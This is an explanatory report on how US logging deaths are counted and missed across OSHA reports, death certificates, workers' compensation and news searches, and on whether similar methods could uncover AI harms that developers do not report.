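# Counting Logging Deaths from News Reports, and Whether the Method Can Track Unreported AI Harms

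## What is being compared, and why start with logging?

When a worker dies on the job in the United States, the employer usually has to report the death to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator. The official yearly count, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries (CFOI), also draws on death certificates, police reports, news stories and other sources, which federal and state staff gather and match case by case. Logging, which means felling trees and moving timber for sale, has the highest death rate of any occupation in the Bureau's current table.

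Artificial intelligence (AI) is beginning to get its own reporting rules. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes laws in the European Union, California and New York that define serious events companies must report to a government, as well as separate projects that collect AI harms from the press. The rules are new, and there is little evidence yet of how much they miss. People who count logging deaths have faced the same problem for decades, and they have some idea of how many extra cases turn up when someone searches for them.

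### The work and how it kills

Logging workers held about 44,300 jobs in 2024, and 29% of them were self-employed, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Logging Workers*. Machine operators held 30,900 of these jobs. They fell trees with harvesters, drag the trunks to a loading area with skidders, and lift them onto trucks. Fallers held another 5,600. They cut trees with chainsaws, typically where large machines cannot reach.

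In Oregon, where much of the timber stands on steep slopes, crews often haul logs by cable. The workers who fasten cables round the logs have to coordinate with the engineer who runs the hauling machine and with the people at the landing, where the logs arrive. *Addressing Persistent Logging Hazards Through Accessible Yarding and Loading Safety Training* (Hurtado, Boyd and colleagues, 2026) describes remote sites, small firms with no dedicated safety trainer, and recruits who have barely seen such rigging. A cab protects a machine's operator from falling timber, and *Perspectives on Forest Operations Safety* (Garland, Berthiaume and colleagues, 2024) counts mechanisation among the biggest contributors to safety. It adds that the places machines cannot harvest are often the most hazardous, and workers on foot have to harvest them.

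In *The facts of the faller*, Janocha and Hopler (2018) found that 74% of the 655 logging deaths in the census from 2006 to 2015 involved trees or logs. In 110 cases, two separate trees or logs contributed to the death. Specialised logging and wood-processing machinery played a part in 17%, and transportation incidents accounted for 15%. The pattern held in 2024, when contact with objects or equipment caused 40 of 51 deaths, according to WFTV's *Federal data shows logging and fishing jobs have highest death rates*.

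Oregon's fatality programme recorded 115 logging deaths between 2003 and 2023. Hurtado and colleagues attribute 50 of them to workers being struck by equipment, trees or logs, and 40 to motor vehicles. The vehicle share, 35%, is more than twice the national one. Some of the gap may come from classification, since Oregon's vehicle category includes accidents with logging equipment and workers run over by vehicles. Anyone comparing two counts of the same kind of death first has to check how each programme defined its categories.

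### Counts, rates and the size of the workforce

In 2024, the latest year in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Rate and number of fatal work injuries in selected occupations*, 51 logging workers died, a rate of 110.4 per 100,000 full-time equivalent workers. The rate for all workers was 3.3, so logging was about 33 times as deadly as the average job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) has scheduled the 2025 census for release on December 16, 2026.

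A full-time equivalent is 2,000 hours of work a year, whether one person works them or several do. A rate is the number of deaths (the numerator) divided by the amount of exposure (the denominator), which here is hours of work. For AI, the denominator might be miles driven or conversations held.

The table compares 2024 with 2016 and 2022. The logging figures for 2016 come from *Human Factors Affecting Logging Injury Incidents in Idaho*, and those for 2022 come from Garland and colleagues. The all-worker rates come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fatal work injuries down in 2024* (2026).

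| Year | Logging deaths | Logging deaths per 100,000 full-time workers | All-worker rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 91 | 136 | 3.6 |
| 2022 | 54 | 100.7 | 3.7 |
| 2024 | 51 | 110.4 | 3.3 |

Between 2022 and 2024, logging deaths fell but the death rate rose, because the workforce shrank faster than deaths did. Dividing deaths by the rate gives roughly 53,600 full-time equivalent workers in 2022 and 46,200 in 2024. Neither change is strong evidence that logging became safer or more dangerous. If deaths occur independently, chance alone will typically move a yearly count near 51 by about seven in either direction. The workforce figures are uncertain too, because the hours behind them come partly from a survey of a sample of households, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026) warns of sampling error in the rates for that reason.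 Janocha and Hopler also note that logging's rates vary more than those of other jobs because it has so few workers.

Missed cases also matter more when the numbers are small. At the 2024 level, each logging death the census missed would lower the published rate by about 2.2 per 100,000, which is two-thirds of the all-worker rate. Missing ten deaths among the 5,070 in the whole census would barely change the national rate, but missing the same number in logging would change the account of how dangerous the job is.

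### Formal channels and what lies outside them

A formal channel is a route by which a responsible party must or may report an incident to an authority, such as an employer's report to OSHA. Under-reporting is the gap between the incidents that happened and those that reached a given channel, and it can happen without anyone breaking a rule. *Fatalities in Oil and Gas Extraction Database*, which describes a federal count of deaths in that industry, notes that OSHA does not investigate the deaths of self-employed workers, so these deaths never appear in the sources OSHA supplies. Almost 40% of the loggers who died between 2006 and 2015 were self-employed.

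The oil and gas database is an example of surveillance, which in public health means the continuous collection and analysis of data on injuries or disease. Surveillance staff work from source documents, meaning any records that help to show that an incident happened, such as death certificates, police reports or news stories. Most of these documents exist for another purpose, such as telling local readers about an accident.

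Suppose 50 loggers die in a region over several years and employers report 35 of the deaths, so 15 go unreported to the formal channel. A researcher then searches newspapers and finds 30 deaths, 22 of which employers had reported. The other eight bring the known total to 43, leaving seven deaths on neither list. In practice, nobody knows that 50 loggers died, so the researcher has to judge from the two lists and their overlap how many cases are still missing.

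News stories therefore reduce the shortfall only if they report deaths missing from the regulator's files. A search that found 30 deaths, all of them already in the files, would confirm those records and perhaps fill in details, but it would not reduce the shortfall.

### What counts as an AI incident

It is usually easy to tell whether a logger has died, but people disagree about what to count when tracking AI harms. The AI Incident Database is a public archive that editors build from news reports and other public documents. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an event in which an AI system allegedly contributed to harm to people, property or the environment, or nearly did. A near harm counts only if the events could easily have led to harm and something outside the system interrupted them. For example, a robot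 that moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects the fault and shuts itself down usually does not.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, defines an incident differently. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* requires actual harm: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm is a "hazard".

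The two definitions can classify the same event differently. On the morning of January 7, 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi in Phoenix reportedly drove onto light-rail tracks and stopped as a train approached. The passenger got out, and the car continued along the tracks near another train. No collision or injury was reported. The AI Incident Database lists this as *Incident 1541* (2026). Under the OECD's definition it would be a hazard rather than an incident, unless someone argued that a car on the line had disrupted critical infrastructure. The two definitions will therefore give different yearly totals even if both organisations read the same newspapers, so the difference should not be mistaken for under-reporting.

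Sidhu and colleagues find the same split more widely, with most policy definitions requiring actual harm and several others including harm that might have happened. They also point out that it is unclear whether to count one incident or hundreds when one model harms many people, or when the same fault recurs in many places where companies have deployed it. This problem hardly arises with logging because deaths are counted by person, so a tree that kills two loggers adds two to the count.

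The narrower usage fits a comparison with deaths better, so an AI incident here means an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. Near misses, such as the one with the car in Phoenix, are a separate category.

### The question, and why deaths are the easy case

A single formal reporting channel misses some logging deaths, and people who search outside it find some of them. The question is whether searching news reports, court files, medical records and other public traces can also uncover serious AI harms that the company responsible has not reported. The hardest cases are harms for which only the developer, the company that built the model, has evidence.

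The nearest published work, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), addresses the slightly different question of how to set up a reporting system, including what kind of agency should run it, when reporting should be compulsory and how to treat near misses. A well-designed system would presumably miss fewer harms. To find out how many fewer, someone outside the system would still need cases that did not come through it.

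An outsider can find a case only if the harm leaves a trace that the responsible party doesn't control, and someone connects that trace to its cause in a document the outsider can get. A death at work usually meets both conditions. It leaves a body and a death certificate, there are usually witnesses, and a coroner or the police may investigate. For the 2024 census, staff reviewed more than 25,500 source documents, about five for each of the 5,070 deaths they counted. They lacked a second document to verify the link with work for only 34 of those deaths. This is impressive documentation of the deaths they found, but it can't show how many others left too little evidence to be found.

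Nonfatal injuries are much harder to count than deaths. *Traumatic injuries among Alaska's young workers* cites a Canadian study in which 27% of young workers who lost time to an injury failed to report it to their employer or a doctor. *Trends in Workplace Injuries in Slovak Forest Enterprises* says that minor injuries among self-employed forestry workers are neither recorded nor reported to the labour inspectorate. Janocha and Hopler give 8,380 nonfatal injuries and illnesses with days away from work among American loggers between 2006 and 2015, but that total also leaves out the self-employed, whom the count of deaths includes.

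Even deaths are not always easy to count. The Slovak study notes that self-employed forest workers often work alone, so their deaths are less likely to have witnesses than deaths on a crew. If a man dies under a tree on his own land, someone has to decide whether he was cutting timber to sell or firewood for the house. Workers also do not always die on the day they are injured. The 2024 census includes 215 deaths from injuries suffered in an earlier year, and reporters may have lost interest by the time of the death.

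An AI system can also contribute to a death. There is then a body and a death certificate, as there would be for a logger, but evidence linking the death to the system may be missing. A tree lying across a logger is good evidence of what killed him. A death certificate will rarely mention a chatbot, and the relevant conversation may survive only in the developer's system records, which show what its software did and when. For AI harms short of death, such as fraud or a wrongly refused benefit, there may be no certificate, and the victim may not know that an AI system was involved.

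An outside search could find a larger share of AI harms than of logging deaths, because an AI incident can get more publicity. In Phoenix, a bystander filmed the car and a transit employee saw it on the tracks at around nine in the morning, InsideEVs reported, but it had gone by the time the police arrived. A local television station ran the story although nobody was hurt. Its report is the only one attached to the incident's entry in the AI Incident Database, which an editor created more than five months later. A logger's death on a remote slope will have a death certificate, but it may get only a paragraph in a county newspaper or no coverage at all.

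## Why do official reports miss some logging deaths?

Officials may learn of a logger's death from the employer's report to OSHA, from a death certificate, or from a claim for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured workers and the families of those who die. Each kind of record has its own rules about whom it covers, so some deaths fall outside one set of rules and a few outside all three.

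Nobody has a complete list of work deaths to check these records against, so researchers take one state, gather deaths from several sources, remove the duplicates and treat the combined list as the total. A source's capture rate is the share of that total it contains. *Effectiveness of source documents for identifying fatal occupational injuries* (Stout and Bell, 1991) brought together ten state studies of this kind, covering all industries.

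| Source | Average capture rate | Average share of deaths found in this source alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death certificates | 81% | 36% |
| Medical examiner records | 61% | 12% |
| Workers' compensation files | 57% | 17% |
| OSHA fatality reports | 32% | under 1% |
| Reports to state health or labour departments | 27% | 5% (labour departments) |

The rates behind these averages varied widely between states. Medical examiners, who investigate violent and unexpected deaths, had records of 90% of the deaths in one state and 32% in another. OSHA's share ranged from 21% to 42%, partly because the California and New Jersey studies used its investigation reports, and OSHA does not investigate every death it hears about. All these rates are probably too high, because the researchers divided by the number of deaths on the combined list, which omits any death that no source recorded.

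Even so, OSHA's records, which depend on employers, held only about a third of the known deaths, and researchers who had already searched the other sources would have found almost no new ones there. Employers didn't necessarily conceal the rest. Stout and Bell point out that their figures measure how useful each source is for finding deaths, and that OSHA was never responsible for recording many of the missing ones.

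### Whom the OSHA rule leaves out

eCFR's *Reporting fatalities, hospitalizations, amputations, and losses of an eye*, the current text of the federal rule, gives an employer eight hours to report a death. The limit is 24 hours for an amputation, the loss of an eye or an admission to hospital for treatment. If the employer learns of the event late, the clock starts when the news arrives. The duty is broad in one respect: firms too small to have to keep routine injury records must still report deaths, according to OSHA's *Reporting Fatalities and Severe Injuries/Illnesses*. When researchers collected the data behind the table, the deadline for a death was 48 hours, a rule that the Federal Register (1994) describes as essentially unchanged since 1971.

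OSHA's reporting rule has gaps that matter for logging. Employers do not have to report a death that occurs more than 30 days after the accident, or one caused by a crash on a public road outside a construction zone. A company therefore does not have to tell OSHA when its driver dies because a log truck overturns on such a road. If the company is required to keep injury records, it must record the death there, but those records stay with the company.

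Self-employed loggers have no employer to report their deaths. They made up only 25% of all loggers in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' review of the decade to 2015 but almost 40% of the deaths, so a self-employed logger was nearly twice as likely to die at work as an employee. Employer reports will therefore cover a smaller share of logging deaths than of loggers.

Official reports also miss some deaths among people cutting timber on farms. OSHA does not regard a farmer's parents, spouse or children as employees (*Enforcement Exemptions and Limitations under the Annual Appropriations Act*, 2024). Congress also forbids OSHA to spend its money on enforcement at farms with ten or fewer employees, unless the farm has run a temporary labour camp in the past year. If a hired hand on an exempt farm dies felling a tree, OSHA cannot investigate, even if it learns of the death from the news.

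Logging companies are not farms under this rule, so OSHA can investigate a death at a logging firm of any size. Under a milder restriction, OSHA may not make routine safety inspections of firms with ten or fewer employees in "low-hazard" industries, though it may respond to a death, an imminent danger, a complaint from a current employee or an accident that puts two workers in hospital. If only one worker goes to hospital, the employer has to report it, but OSHA may not inspect in response. States with their own safety programmes can pay for the forbidden inspections themselves.

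An industry is low-hazard if its rate of injuries that lead to time off, lighter duties or a job transfer is below the private-sector average. HIOSH's *Enforcement Exemptions and Limitations Under the Annual Appropriations Act* (2026), a directive from Hawaii's safety regulator, reproduces the federal list of low-hazard industries for 2026. Logging is on the list because its official rate of these injuries is below average, even though loggers have the highest death rate of any occupation in the country.

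### The box on the death certificate

Every death gets a certificate, regardless of who the worker or employer was. Officials depend on an item on the certificate that records whether the injury happened at work. The person certifying the death has to decide this, and had no standard definition to follow until 1992, according to *Occupational Injury Mortality Surveillance in the United States* (Layne, 2004).

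*Assessing Data Sources for State-Level Occupational Fatality Rates* (Hammond, Rischitelli and Zoller, 2012) tested the "at work" item on Oregon death certificates by comparing them with the case files of the state's fatality programme, whose staff also read police and medical examiner reports. For 2003 to 2007, the programme had 352 deaths and the state had 350 certificates marked "at work", but only 276 deaths were on both lists. The certificates missed 76 of the programme's cases and included 74 deaths that did not meet the programme's criteria, such as heart attacks and injuries suffered in other states.

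Of the 76 missed deaths, 29% involved motor vehicles, 21% were of farm, ranch or fishing workers, 20% involved aircraft and 13% involved violence. In another 9%, the worker died some time after the accident. Only 4%, about three deaths, were plain accidents at work where the certifier did not mark the box. Most errors came from cases where it is hard to tell whether someone was working, and more careful form-filling would not fix many of them. The size of the problem is less certain, because Hammond and colleagues could not reconcile their result with an earlier comparison by Biddle and Marsh, which found that at least 93% of cases matched in Oregon.

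National figures also show a gap. Layne compared a federal file of death certificates marked "at work" with CFOI. For 1992 to 1997, the file had 31,643 civilian deaths, 85% of the 37,023 in CFOI. The share was lowest in 1994, at 83%, and highest in 1995, at 88%. The new definition of 1992 evidently did not close the gap, at least in its first years.

The main early study of American logging deaths, *Logging Fatalities in the United States by Region, Cause of Death* (Myers and Fosbroke, 1994), used this same certificate file. Myers and Fosbroke selected everyone aged 16 or over who had died of an external cause between 1980 and 1988, whose certificate had a "yes" in the work box, and whose industry was logging. They found 1,323 deaths, then removed 45 managers because the employment figures they used left managers out. The 1,278 deaths they analysed averaged 142 a year. Falling objects killed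 636 of these workers, including 431 killed by a tree that someone had felled.

If certificates missed logging deaths as often as they missed deaths in the average state study, the true number of logging deaths in those nine years was above 1,600. This rough guess could be low, because Stout and Bell found road deaths especially likely to lack the work mark, and logging has many road deaths. Myers and Fosbroke still counted 152 traffic deaths, 12% of their total. Today's OSHA rule would exempt employers from reporting nearly all of them.

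### Who has no workers' compensation

A workers' compensation claim is good evidence that someone died at work, because the insurer has a financial reason to check. But a claim is only possible if the worker was covered. Oregon's law leaves out the self-employed, contractors, casual labourers, corporate officers and several other groups, so a faller who works under contract or a driver who owns his log truck may be uninsured.

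Hammond and colleagues found that the compensation files included only 161, or 46%, of the 352 deaths that Oregon's programme counted. The files were more complete for forestry and logging, where they omitted 15 deaths, a third of that industry's total. They omitted 84% of transportation deaths and 34 of the 44 deaths among workers aged 65 or over. They also included 37 deaths that the programme did not count, mostly of Oregon workers who had died in other states.

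Oregon's safety regulator also uses insurance cover to decide which deaths fall within its programme, so an uninsured logger is likely to be missing from both sets of official figures. Someone who compared the two lists would see that they agreed well and might conclude that few deaths were missing. But agreement is only reassuring if the lists tend to miss different deaths. This matters when researchers use the overlap between lists to estimate how many deaths are missing from all of them.

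### Deaths filed under another industry

A death can be in the official records and still be missing from the count of logging deaths. Statistical agencies sort deaths by industry (what the employer does) and by occupation (what the worker does). A man who drives a truck for a logging company belongs to the logging industry, but his occupation is truck driver. Only 65.5% of the workers in Myers and Fosbroke's study had a logging occupation. Another 11% (141 men) drove trucks, and a count by occupation alone would have missed them.

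Oregon's count of logging deaths varied with the source and with whether deaths were grouped by industry or occupation. Between 2003 and 2007, the state fatality programme recorded 352 work deaths and the federal census recorded 356, under similar rules. By industry, the state programme counted 44 deaths in forestry and logging and the census counted 34. By occupation, the state programme counted 24 loggers and the census counted 32. The census withholds some small numbers to protect privacy, which may explain some of the difference. Hammond and colleagues could not tell how much, because the confidentiality rules also stopped them from comparing individual cases.

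Death certificates can also miss logging deaths because they record the person's "usual" job, which Layne describes as the one held for longest. Someone who farmed for thirty years and then spent two seasons felling timber will probably be listed as a farmer. Conversely, a lifelong logger who dies in his first month at a sawmill could be listed as a logger.

Landscapers do some of the same work as loggers, including felling trees. *Occupational tree felling fatalities* (2021) used an OSHA database to find 314 workers who died while felling trees between 2010 and mid-2020, and divided them between logging and landscaping. Separating the two industries is useful for some purposes, since falls from a height were a different problem in each. But a researcher studying the dangers of tree felling would miss some of the deaths by looking only at logging.

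Several of these gaps can affect the same death. Suppose a farmer with two employees is cutting timber to sell from his own woodland, and a tree kills him. No one notifies OSHA because he was self-employed, and OSHA could not investigate even if it knew. He had no workers' compensation. The certifier may not mark the death as work-related, and even if the certifier does, the death certificate will list his industry as farming. The official logging total will omit his death, even though all the forms may be in order.

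### Workers missing from the workforce figures

Alamgir, Martínez-Pachon and colleagues (2014), in *The Critical Need for Improved Enumeration and Surveillance of the Logging Workforce*, argue that some loggers are not counted at all because surveys define "work" and "employment" in different ways. Those most likely to be missed are informal workers (including immigrants), unpaid family members, partners in unincorporated businesses and people at very small firms. The article is a commentary and does not estimate how many workers or deaths are missing.

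It is also hard to count how many people work in logging. A monthly federal survey of employers combines logging with mining in its state figures. A quarterly census of employment has county figures for logging, but the agencies withhold most of them for confidentiality. Federal data on businesses without employees, where the self-employed should appear, combine logging with forestry. Alamgir and colleagues conclude that the lack of a reliable count of workers has been a key barrier to working out who is at risk.

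The household survey behind the national death rates samples too few households to estimate the number of loggers in a single state. In Oregon, which had more loggers than any other state, it covered 1,130 households and produced an estimate of zero loggers in both May and November 2004. Hammond and colleagues instead used a survey of employers and assumed that another 30% of the workforce was self-employed. From 12 deaths among tree fallers in five years, they calculated a rate of 241 per 100,000 a year, but sampling error in the workforce figure alone meant the rate could have been anywhere from 176 to 378.

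Missing workers can distort a death rate in either direction. If an informal logger dies and nobody records either the death or the job, the published rate may look normal. If the death is counted but the worker is left out of the workforce total, the rate comes out too high. Myers and Fosbroke's rates were too high for this reason, because their employment data excluded the self-employed. They compared regions on the assumption that this inflated the rate equally everywhere. The Central hardwood states had 394 deaths per 100,000 workers, compared with 87 in the Lake States. The hardwood businesses typically consisted of two or three men, so they may have had more self-employed workers. That could explain some of the difference, but it could explain all of it only if nearly four-fifths of the Central workforce were self-employed and nobody in the Lake States was.

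### Innocent gaps and deliberate ones

Deliberate under-reporting differs from all these gaps because the employer knows of a death or injury and has a duty to report it, but does not. To measure it, a researcher has to exclude workers the reporting rule doesn't cover, then check whether employers reported the remaining deaths. Stout and Bell cite several studies from the 1980s and 1990 that suggest "substantial underreporting" to OSHA of deaths within its jurisdiction, though they did not do this check themselves.

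An employer may fail to report a death without meaning to conceal it. The owner of a three-man firm may not know the rule, or may believe that a heart attack does not count, although employers have to report those too. What the employer wrote down at the time can help explain the failure. According to Layne, the National Research Council, which advises the US government, recommended in 1987 that deaths found in certificates, insurance claims and other sources be matched against employers' injury records. If a company had recorded a death as work-related but never reported it, it could hardly claim not to have known.

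Employers can hide nonfatal injuries much more easily than deaths. An employer cannot stop a doctor from certifying a death, but often decides alone whether to record a crushed hand. The national injury statistics depend on those records. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026), private employers reported 2.4 million cases in 2025, the lowest number in a series that began in 2003. Either safer workplaces or less honest record-keeping could produce such a fall. Compensation claims are not a reliable check either. Hammond and colleagues note that serious undercounting of injuries in that system led to a Congressional report in 2008.

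Logging's reported injuries look suspiciously low compared with its deaths. About 400 of the loggers who died between 2006 and 2015 were employees, and employers reported 8,380 injuries and illnesses with days off work, or roughly 21 for each death. The national ratio is about 166 to one, based on 842,500 cases with days off in 2025 and 5,070 deaths in 2024. It would be even higher if it excluded deaths among the self-employed, as the logging ratio does.

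Some of this has innocent explanations. A falling tree is more likely to kill than a slip in a warehouse, so logging should have fewer injuries per death. The injury figures also come from a survey, and survey estimates for such a small industry can be unreliable. In Oregon, the rate of logging injuries that led to time off, restricted work or a transfer fell from 4.6 per 100 workers in 2021 to 1.9 in 2024, with no result for 2023, according to the Oregon Department of Consumer and Business Services. It is hard to believe that the work became more than twice as safe in three years. The Canadian study of young workers found that workers hide injuries too. The low ratio is a reason to suspect employers of withholding injuries, but it can't show how many they withhold. To find out, someone would have to check whether loggers' work injuries treated at hospitals appear in their employers' records.

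AI developers are more like an employer reporting a worker's injured hand than one reporting a logger's death. When a chatbot harms a user without killing them, the developer that holds the only record may also decide whether the harm is serious enough to report. The logging evidence is a reason to doubt reports made under those conditions, but it does not show how often companies abuse that discretion.

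Under-reporting can also weaken the checks that might expose it. OSHA's low-hazard list uses injury rates that employers supply, so if enough logging firms leave injuries out, the industry looks safer and its small firms are exempt from routine inspections. A single firm can barely change the industry's average, so the exemption gives any one owner little reason to lie. But the effect is the same if injuries are missing because of ignorance, a small survey sample or workers' reluctance to report them.

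## How do safety programmes find the missing deaths in news and public reports?

Before CFOI began, estimates of how many Americans died from work injuries ranged from 3,000 to 10,000 a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries Supporting Statement* (2025). The Bureau based its own estimate on a survey of about 280,000 workplaces. Studies found that deaths were missing from this survey and from the files of regulators, insurers and the offices that register deaths. In 1989 and 1990, the Bureau and agencies in Texas and Colorado tested a method of gathering existing records of each death and matching them case by case. Thirty-two states adopted the method in 1991, and national figures start in 1992. Employers do not have to report to CFOI, and its staff contact them only to fill in or confirm details.

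CFOI already includes deaths that staff found in news stories, so it is the more complete count against which to compare any single source, such as employers' reports to OSHA. A researcher who searched the newspapers for 2024 and found only deaths that CFOI had counted could not conclude that newspapers are useless, because state staff had probably read the same stories.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Sources of data on fatal work injuries* lists 2,100 documents from OSHA and 1,133 from state workers' compensation systems for 2024. Even if each document concerned a different death, OSHA's would cover only 41% of the 5,070 deaths and the compensation systems' only 22%.

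CFOI may still miss some deaths. An older version of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook called it "a true census in that few, if any, cases are missing". The current version has dropped that sentence, though completeness is still the stated aim.

### Searching for deaths

State staff do most of the searching. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries*, part of the Bureau's Handbook of Methods, 55 jurisdictions (the states, Washington DC, New York City and three territories) collect documents from the start of each year until late autumn of the next. They make agreements with coroners, police departments and the offices that hold death certificates. The Bureau gets files from federal agencies, including OSHA and the Coast Guard, and passes them on to the states. Government agencies supplied about 15,000 documents a year between 2019 and 2023.

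That figure leaves out news stories, which state staff find themselves through news monitoring, the systematic searching of news reports for incidents to record as cases. To help them, the Bureau of Labor Statistics built a web scraper, a program that collects text from web pages. The scraper finds and indexes articles about workplace deaths so that state staff can search them, according to the Bureau's *Supporting Statement for Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries*. Staff also use reports from funeral homes and from people who knew about the death. Oregon's fatality programme, which is separate from CFOI, sometimes has to ask a local sheriff for details.

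The 2024 census used 2,403 news reports and 4,867 death certificates. These are counts of documents, and many of the news reports will have confirmed deaths that staff already knew about. The census seems to rely less on news than it used to. A chart from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2009) appears to show 3,492 news reports for the 5,840 deaths of 2006, or about 60 for every 100 deaths, compared with 47 in 2024. Newspapers may cover fewer deaths now, or staff may get what they need from official records and save fewer stories.

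A search can miss a death even when a newspaper has covered it. The reporter may write that a tree killed a local man without mentioning that he was cutting timber for work, so a search for "logger" or "workplace" will not find the story. Or the newspaper may report the accident while the man is still alive in hospital, then publish nothing when he dies. Broader search terms would find more of these stories, but staff would also have to read unrelated ones, such as reports of storms blowing trees onto cars.

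### Deciding whether the person was at work

Staff then decide whether the death belongs in the count. The Bureau of Labor Statistics defines work as a legal activity that produces something or provides a service, whether for money, goods or some other benefit, or as a volunteer. CFOI counts deaths whether or not OSHA regulates the job or workers' compensation covers it, so it includes self-employed loggers and family members on small farms.

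The injury must have contributed to the death, but it need not be the main cause, and the person can die any length of time afterwards. CFOI leaves out deaths during ordinary commuting, and it leaves out heart attacks unless an injury played a part.

A farmer killed while felling timber for sale therefore counts, but one killed while cutting his own firewood presumably does not. A man killed while stealing timber does not count either, even if he had a buyer for it.

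Oregon's fatality programme similarly counts a death only if it happened in the state, resulted from a traumatic injury and occurred at work. Hammond and colleagues write that applying these rules takes "a surprising degree of interpretation", especially in deciding whether someone was at work. The hard cases include drivers who may have been commuting, people killed on farms who may have been there for pleasure, and violence that seems related to work but happens elsewhere. News stories rarely answer these questions, so staff may need the police report to find out where a driver was going, or the medical examiner's report to learn whether a man collapsed before a tree hit him.

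### Matching the reports

Several documents may describe the same death. A county newspaper might report that a tree has killed an unnamed man, and a death certificate might arrive weeks later from the state where he was taken to hospital. Staff will count him twice if they don't realise that both documents describe him, but they will miss a death if they mistake two men killed in the same week for one.

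CFOI staff match documents by the dead person's name and other details. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' software checks for duplicates as staff enter cases, and the Bureau checks again by hand and by computer before it produces the tables. When the Bureau sends a state a federal document about a death that meets CFOI's rules, state staff must attach it to a case. This should stop them from setting a report aside because it resembles one they have already seen.

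Automation has been slow. The *Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries* (2019) reported that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had begun using machine learning to link OSHA records to CFOI cases. Six years later, the Bureau was still exploring the technique. It says differences between sources and between states have held back automation more generally.

### Finding a second document

To count a death, CFOI requires two independent documents showing that it was work-related, or one document and a completed questionnaire. When staff check whether a death has only one source, they treat all OSHA reports about it as one document, which makes sense because several reports from the same agency may repeat the same mistake. By the same reasoning, two newspapers that print the same sheriff's statement give staff only one account of the death.

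If the documents don't give enough information, state staff can send a questionnaire to the employer, the doctor or coroner who certified the death, or the person who gave the family details for the death certificate. If nobody replies, they telephone, and then try someone else named in the documents. For the 2023 census, 100 people or organisations responded, 66 of them private employers.

Staff should try other sources before they approach a household, and some states do not allow them to contact relatives at all. This makes it harder to confirm that a self-employed logger's death was work-related. There is no employer to ask, and the coroner may not know why he was there. His wife may be the only person who knows whether he was cutting for a buyer that day.

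States now send far fewer questionnaires. About 15% of deaths needed one from 2013 to 2017, according to the Bureau's 2019 account, compared with about 3% from 2019 to 2023. The Bureau gives no reason for the fall, but staff may have become better at getting documents.

A few deaths still have only one supporting document at the end. CFOI includes them only if the state and the Bureau agree that the document is good enough. In 2011 they accepted seven such deaths, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical notes*. They left out another 101 that states had submitted, because the documents contained too little information and staff could not verify the deaths another way.

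Some of those 101 people were probably not at work when they were injured. But the rule probably also excludes some real work deaths, especially of people who worked alone and left few documents. The same rule could exclude many AI harms, because a victim might appear in only one news story, and the only other document might be in the developer's system records.

### Coding and publishing

Staff then use the documents to code more than 30 details about each death, including the worker's occupation, the employer's industry, the time and the location. Five of the codes describe the injury: its nature, the part of the body affected, the event, the primary source (what caused the injury) and the secondary source (anything else that contributed).

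The Bureau's handbook gives the example of a tractor-trailer that went through a guardrail and a fence and then hit a tree. The event is a vehicle striking an object beside the road, the primary source is the truck, and the secondary source is the tree, because hitting it was the most severe impact. A researcher who looked only for deaths with a tree as the primary source would miss the same crash involving a log truck.

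CFOI records the job a person was doing when they were injured, whereas a death certificate gives their usual job. If a temporary worker sent by a staffing agency dies while working on a logging crew, CFOI counts the death under the agency's industry, though since 2011 it has also recorded the industry in which the person was working.

Changes to the codes limit how far back researchers can follow a trend. The Bureau of Labor Statistics divides its online data into four periods, 1992–2002, 2003–10, 2011–22 and 2023 onwards, and its data tools cannot combine them. Researchers can compare total deaths across these periods, but a change in the count for one kind of accident may come from the new codes.

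The Bureau publishes national tables about a year after the end of the year they cover. It does not revise past years, so if a state discovers a death after the deadline, the published total stays too low.

The Bureau names nobody in its published tables. Everyone who works with the case files, including state staff, takes an oath of confidentiality and can be fined or imprisoned for breaking it. They may use the information only for statistics. Many agencies share their records only on that condition. The Bureau considers these confidential records one of the main reasons its data are so complete.

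Confidentiality also makes the results less useful. The Bureau has published fewer counts since it introduced stricter rules with the 2019 data. This affects logging more than most industries, because a state may have only two or three logging deaths in a year. Researchers can apply to use the individual cases, but only for statistical work, and four organisations were doing so when the Bureau described the programme in 2025. CFOI also cannot be used to enforce the reporting rules, because staff who find a death that an employer should have reported to OSHA cannot pass on the employer's name from their confidential files.

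### A logging death in Kentucky

State Fatality Assessment and Control Evaluation (FACE) programmes, including Oregon's, publish much more about individual deaths. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency, funds them. NIOSH and state investigators have looked into logging deaths since FACE began in 1982, according to NIOSH's *Logging Safety*.

The investigators visit the site of a death and interview managers, witnesses and other workers, but they do not ask relatives for interviews. NIOSH's *About State Fatality Assessment and Control Evaluation™ (FACE) Programs* explains that the investigators do not enforce safety rules or assign blame, and that their reports leave out the names of workers and employers. They investigate only selected deaths, although some programmes also keep a list of every work death in the state.

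Kentucky keeps such a list. *Fatal Injuries Caused by Logs Rolling Off Trucks* (Struttmann and Scheerer, 2001) describes seven deaths from the list. One victim was a 52-year-old self-employed logger with at least 25 years' experience. In October 1995 he took a load of logs to a sawmill, stacked three or four feet above the stakes that held them on the truck. He started unloading alone, unhooked the chains on one side and walked round to unhook those on the other. A log rolled off, struck the back of his head and pinned him to the ground.

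Struttmann and Scheerer do not say how the programme first heard about him. Suppose staff read a local newspaper story about a man killed by a log at a sawmill. They would first have to find out whether he was there to work, since he might have been a customer buying boards. Once they knew he was delivering logs for sale, they would look for a death certificate with the same name and date, both to have a second document and to confirm that he died of the injury. They could not count on an employer's report to OSHA, because he had no employer.

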